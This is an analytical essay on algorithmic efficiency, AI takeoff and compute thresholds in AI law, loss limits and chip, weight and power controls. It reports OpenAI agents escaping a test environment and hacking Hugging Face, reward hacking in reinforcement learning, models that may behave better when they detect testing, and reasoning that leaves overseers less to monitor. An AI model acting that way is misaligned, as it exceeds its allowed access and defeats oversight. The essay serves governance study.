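The 75-fold rate soon slows, so nine months is optimistic. During a software explosion, the algorithmic part is the one that matters because no better chips arrive. Before that, companies also benefit from cheaper hardware and competition, so the 13-fold rate is a better guide. The first automated researchers could therefore exist for a year or more before companies used them widely.

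New models can also be both more capable and cheaper to use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the Frontier-Bench test at a lower cost per task. Anthropic said it achieved similar performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average.

For takeoff, the market price of inference matters less than what else a company could do with its chips. An AI company runs its own models without paying the markup, but it can't use the chips it gives to automated researchers to train models or serve customers. If demand pushes up the rental price of chips, as it did in 2026, AI labor becomes more expensive even though the algorithms haven't changed. A company might still use AI researchers that cost more than people if finishing first is worth the extra cost.

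### When power is the limit

If companies can't get enough electricity, the amount of compute they can run depends on operations per joule. Growth in effective compute then has three parts:

growth in effective compute = growth in power × growth in FLOP per joule × algorithmic factor

Suppose the power available to a company grows 20% a year and its chips become 40% more efficient each year, which is the trend for leading hardware. Its physical compute then grows about 1.7-fold a year instead of the historical 4.1-fold. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year instead of 11.5-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress continues at 63% of its old pace, or at 76% if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

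A higher measured rate of algorithmic progress per training FLOP suggests that a power limit would slow AI progress less, provided the rate holds when compute growth slows. It may not, because part of the rate may come from methods that work better in larger training runs, and researchers would have fewer chips for experiments than if compute had kept growing at its old pace.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a forecast on this basis. A time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but the paper argues that rapid growth in compute may have driven this trend. The paper forecasts that, if OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI agents will complete month-long tasks with 80%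 reliability seven years later than the trend suggests.

METR's findings at Anthropic don't refute this forecast, because the acceleration there happened while compute was still growing. But they make a long delay less likely if AI systems can supply enough extra research labor to offset slower growth in compute. Whether AI systems can do this depends on how well labor substitutes for compute and on whether the best new algorithms need larger training runs.

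## What the choice implies for rules based on compute

Governments that want to monitor the most capable AI models need to identify them, preferably before they are built. Several use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Because the threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, each gain in capability per training FLOP lets a more capable model stay below it.

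### The legal thresholds

| Law | Training compute | Money test | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | More than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or distillation from such a model at a cost above $5 million | More than $100 million spent on compute for such models | Amended before it started |
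| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | January 2027 |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model lacks these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after weighing criteria that include its parameters, training cost, energy use and benchmark results. Regulators can therefore consider every denominator commonly used to measure algorithmic progress except inference tokens. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold in response to developments such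 as algorithmic improvements.

California's law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says California still has to work out which companies the law should cover. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

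The laws count slightly different FLOP. The EU includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't explicitly include synthetic data. Neither explicitly includes the experiments that preceded the final run.

The difference matters most for distillation. The 10-billion-parameter student in the earlier example took 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and producing the teacher's outputs took another 2 × 10^23. If European regulators treat those outputs as synthetic data, the student's official compute is more than four times as high in Europe as in California. Neither count includes the 6 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the teacher. The first version of New York's law addressed this problem by covering distilled models at a much lower cost than other models.

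All the thresholds count operations regardless of the number of bits, so a developer who switches from 32-bit to 8-bit operations saves money and energy without changing the count.

### How a fixed threshold ages

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by an annual factor g, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

The table follows a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP. The rates are the extrapolated gain since the LSTM (2.1), the familiar estimate for pretraining (3), the Rosetta Stone study's rate (6) and MIRI's median for catch-up progress (16).

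| Annual factor | After one year | After three years | Time to fall to 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1× | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 37 months |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |

Even at the slowest rate of progress, the compute needed for a capability that once triggered California's law would fall below that law's threshold almost at once, and below Europe's in a little over three years. At the fastest rate, it would fall below Europe's within a year.

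MIRI's rate includes distillation from stronger models, which makes it a poor guide to takeoff but a useful one for setting thresholds. A threshold's usefulness depends on how soon another developer can reproduce an existing capability, and that developer can learn from the stronger model. But extending the rate over three years implies a 4,096-fold reduction in compute, and the compute needed is unlikely to fall that fast for all abilities. A run of 10^26 FLOP would shrink to 2.4 × 10^22. Under Chinchilla scaling, the larger run suits a model of about 900 billion parameters and the smaller run suits one of 14 billion. Li's results on factual questions suggest that the smaller model would score about 29 points lower. A threshold that guards against a skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, may therefore become outdated much faster than one that guards against broad knowledge.

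A fixed threshold can also become too low. If its purpose is to pick out only the largest training runs, and those grow 4.1-fold a year, it would have to rise from 10^26 to about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in three years. Otherwise, it covers more and more developers who are far from the frontier. To keep tracking one fixed capability, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period, assuming the compute needed for that capability falls 3-fold a year. No fixed threshold can serve both purposes, and lawmakers have rarely said which they want.

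### More actors, and a moving frontier

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave the standard account of this tension in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They combine cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one quantity, the fall in the cost of training a model to a given performance. As that cost falls, more actors can afford to reach a given performance (the access effect), and every actor can reach a higher performance on the same budget (the performance effect). Large developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

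Suppose one company can spend $1 billion on a training run and another can spend $10 million. If a dollar buys 4.2 times as much effective compute each year, as the pretraining and hardware trends together imply, the smaller company reaches the larger one's original level after a little over three years. By then, the larger company's effective compute has also grown by a factor of 100. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the capability gap between them is unchanged.

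The access effect is best measured in training dollars, at the rate of catch-up progress, because most newcomers are short of money. FLOP is the better measure for a country that can't buy enough chips at any price. Many people gain access without training a model, and for them the relevant measure is parameters if they download one and inference dollars if they pay to use one.

The performance effect depends on capability per training FLOP in the largest runs. Cheaper hardware contributes only by letting the leaders afford more FLOP. Methods that save more compute in larger runs widen the leaders' advantage, while distillation narrows it because it helps only those who are behind.

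Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should concentrate first on the large developers, where dangerous capabilities are likely to appear, and use the time before they spread to prepare defenses. A compute threshold fits the first half of that advice but does little about the later spread. Published rates of progress differ most in how long a warning period they imply. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, the warning lasts 25 months if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year and 10 months if it improves 16× a year.

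### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

The plan assumes that frontier models are above the threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to algorithmic progress. He thought a developer could stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its research (机器之心 gives the fullest account of the argument). Compute was still perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it, though much of that use is not counted in the total for a single model.

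According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss strong models if used alone, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers.

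McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals, although outsiders can't check the efficiency claim. The lower threshold would also match Europe's, which Anthropic has to meet anyway. It's a good fix but a temporary one, because a tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress if the compute needed for a capability falls 3-fold a year, and 15 months if it falls 6-fold.

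McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for a gap that had already appeared. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a hack that hurt nobody might not qualify at any level of compute.

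An older bill, SB 1047, would not necessarily have done better. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both, thinks Newsom should have accepted the original. But SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, plus a cost test of $100 million. Although Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, SB 53 kept a size threshold.

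The disclosure also alarmed people who want international agreements on AI. Many proposed agreements rely on verification through compute, with inspectors monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing them was supposed to be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, small unmonitored clusters could train dangerous models sooner. Another commenter added that a secret project would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long.

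Vladimir Nesov replied on the same page that "most" leaves room for the largest models to be well above the line. He guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may not have been. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods discovered since then give a threefold gain, reproducing it would still take 10^26 FLOP. These are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. The disclosure weakens compute verification by an amount that depends on the compute used to train the few strongest models, which Anthropic hasn't published.

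Even the published figure might not settle a model's legal status. It reportedly includes post-training, but the public statements don't make clear whether it includes generating synthetic data, which Europe counts. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above 10^26 operations, so Anthropic could have company-wide duties while most of its models fall outside the definition of a frontier model.

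### A first filter, or the wrong measure

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the best case for keeping compute thresholds. Training compute correlates with capability and risk. A developer can calculate it before training starts, at almost no cost, and an outsider can check it against records of chip use. Benchmark results, user numbers and expert judgments of risk lack at least one of these properties. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, so they would use it only as a first filter to select models for notification and testing. The tests would then determine what safety measures a model needs. Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to update the threshold and add other metrics.

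A first filter should err toward including harmless models, because that leads only to some paperwork and a test, while a dangerous model below the threshold gets no further scrutiny. Algorithmic progress lets dangerous models fall below the threshold. Cutting the threshold tenfold catches some of them but also includes more harmless ones, which is why Anthropic's proposal is compatible with Heim and Koessler's argument.

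Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, doubts that compute thresholds are a good filter. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Much of what makes a model useful or dangerous comes from techniques that add little to the FLOP count, such as distillation, better data and longer reasoning at inference. Her prediction that capable models would fall below the thresholds has held up well, but her claim that compute is a poor guide to risk has held up less well, because the companies with the most dangerous capabilities in 2026 were also among those with the most chips.

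Hooker recommends thresholds that change over time, set for example at a percentile of the compute used for models released that year, and an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentile would stop the number of covered models from growing without limit, but it wouldn't catch a capable model trained efficiently enough to fall below it. If Anthropic's rivals use more compute for equally capable models, a rule that covers the top few percent by FLOP could cover the rivals' models and miss Anthropic's.

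### Counting dollars, inference or ability

New York's first version and SB 1047 both added a cost test to the FLOP count, to spare universities and small companies. As a marker of capability, a dollar threshold goes out of date faster than a FLOP threshold, because better methods reduce both the FLOP and the cost of training, while better hardware reduces only the cost. If algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year and hardware gains are 1.49-fold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1.1 million in three years. That is an 89-fold fall in cost, compared with a 27-fold fall in FLOP.

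The conversion between dollars and compute is also unstable. SB 1047 priced training at the average market rate for cloud computing. At the median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for an H100, and with chips running at half their peak speed, $100 million buys about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP costs well over $100 million. A developer who buys the chips for $26,000 each and uses them for four years pays about $40 million for the same run, not counting electricity and buildings. Rental prices for some chips doubled in the spring of 2026, so a cost threshold based on cloud prices would have covered training runs half as large on those chips.

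A revenue threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the cost of computing. A company with $500 million in sales stays above it no matter how efficient its methods become. But revenue measures a company's ability to bear the cost of regulation, and a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a very capable model while being subject only to the lighter duties.

No law in the table counts inference compute, though it can substitute for training compute. By earlier estimates, using ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as using three to ten times more pretraining compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore, with long reasoning, perform like one trained with 6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and still fall below California's threshold. Regulators would find a direct threshold on inference compute hard to apply, because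 the compute is used after release and customers control much of it. Inference compute used inside a developer is easier to count.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose doing that by limiting the share of a company's chips used for capabilities research. Companies would log each job and its chip-hours, and auditors would check the logs. In an example disclosure, the share devoted to capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but think further auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

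A limit on chip-hours covers the experiments that a per-run threshold misses, and it doesn't become obsolete when models need less compute. It reduces the pace of progress without stopping it. Under the formula Tadepalli used for research labor and compute, cutting research compute from 66 units to 20 slows software progress by about 40%, or by less if AI labor can easily replace experiments. Anthropic has offered compute allocation as one of three public measures of its pace, alongside the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee its agents.

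Tests for dangerous capabilities still need a denominator, because the results depend on how much compute the model uses during the test. OpenAI's o3 did far better when it was run with thousands of dollars of compute per task. A test therefore needs a stated budget of tokens or dollars, and a model that passes as safe at one budget may fail at ten times that budget. Tests also come after training, when someone could already steal the weights or use the model internally. A sensible rule would use a FLOP count to decide which models regulators test, and a generous inference budget when testing them.

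### A common limit on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a different kind of rule. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, but does not know what they will be.

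OpenAI is close to that range. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the pace Cotra and Denain measured since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the average pace since GPT-4o, it would reach 0.70 in about seven months and 0.68 in about eleven.

Loss is more attractive than FLOP as a measure because it falls when methods improve, even if compute stays the same. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks it "directionally much better" than compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki also argues that loss condenses broad ability into one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins.

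Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a regulatory limit. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a good one. To look worse on a capability index, they would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its capability, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

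Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would train smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for that stage, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. As evidence, Kaplan released results from automated audits of four models that went through the same post-training process. Higher audit scores mean more misaligned behavior, and the models are ordered from smallest to largest.

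| Model | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and Fable 5.2 was the model most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could improve its score without improving its conduct. Kaplan concedes this. On the other side, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan answers that the models doing the monitoring will improve too, and considers heavier reinforcement learning the greater risk. That may be right, but the published evidence isn't enough to show it.

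Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support the proposal but consider it weaker than others. They give an absurd example of how to game it, a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a company might have honest reasons for subtler ones, such as predicting several tokens at a time, so cheating would be hard to prove. Larsen and colleagues add that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman researchers, in which case the limit would come too late.

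They worry most about the methods that companies would keep discovering while the limit held. Unused improvements would accumulate, and a thief could take them, or a company that abandoned the agreement could apply them all at once. The size of the jump depends on the rate of progress per training FLOP. After a year under the limit, a company could multiply its effective compute by three on the pretraining estimate, or by ten on Anson Ho's, without adding chips. Larsen and colleagues still favor the limit, because the delay is valuable in itself and the jump may never happen, but they would prefer to combine it with restrictions on algorithmic research.

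In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues more broadly that any rule targeting the ability of finished models lets algorithmic progress accumulate. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on research compute, or a mandatory delay before a company uses a new model for its own research. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures but agrees that a rule about pretraining alone can't be enough. Companies' incompatible tokenizers are a smaller obstacle. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for them was easy and that the post wasn't yet a specific proposal.

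According to Faisal, Kaplan instead wants a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, with loss kept as an early warning. Independent evaluators inside each company would check the figures on unreleased models. Together these measures cover more of what matters than any single limit, but they are much harder to write into law than a number of FLOP, and Kaplan hasn't named the levels at which a company would have to stop.

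### Weights, chips and power

Some controls apply to physical things: files, chips and electricity. Each one weakens with progress on a different denominator.

Progress per parameter fits a capability into a smaller model, which makes it easier to steal and harder to withdraw after release. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, takes about 750 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Qwen3.8-27B, which scored within a point of it on one index, takes 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. If a security team would notice more than 10 gigabytes a day leaving a data center, a thief would need two and a half months to copy the larger file undetected and less than two days to copy the smaller. The relevant count is total rather than active parameters, because a thief has to copy every expert in a mixture-of-experts model. By recent estimates, once developers release weights openly, a capability reaches home graphics cards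 about eight months behind the frontier, where no rule about training runs or data centers applies to it. Obscure factual knowledge spreads more slowly because smaller models can't hold it.

Chip controls limit a country's physical compute. Since 2023, US export rules have rated AI chips mainly by operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation, so a maker can't get around the rules by quoting a different number format. But a country with a fixed stock of chips still benefits from the algorithmic progress its researchers make or copy. Progress per training FLOP improves the models it can build, and progress per inference FLOP increases the number of copies it can run. If progress per training FLOP is 3× a year, a country with a tenth of its rival's training compute is 25 months behind.

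Inspectors search for hidden training runs by looking for large clusters and the power they draw. The next table assumes H100 chips running at half their peak speed for 100 days and drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of server and building power. The last three rows show the compute needed after three years for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP.

| Training compute | Chips | Power |
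| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,300 | 3.2 megawatts |
| 3.7 × 10^24 (3× a year) | 860 | 1.2 megawatts |
| 4.6 × 10^23 (6× a year) | 110 | 150 kilowatts |
| 2.4 × 10^22 (16× a year) | 6 | 8 kilowatts |

A 32-megawatt site is hard to hide, but after three years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, the same run would draw 1.2 megawatts, the load of a large office building. If chips also performed 40% more operations per joule each year, it would draw about 0.4 megawatts. The power needed would then fall 4.2× a year and the FLOP 3×, so an agreement that relies on power use would become outdated faster than one that counts FLOP. A developer could make the run still harder to detect by training more slowly, since taking ten times as long needs only a tenth of the power.
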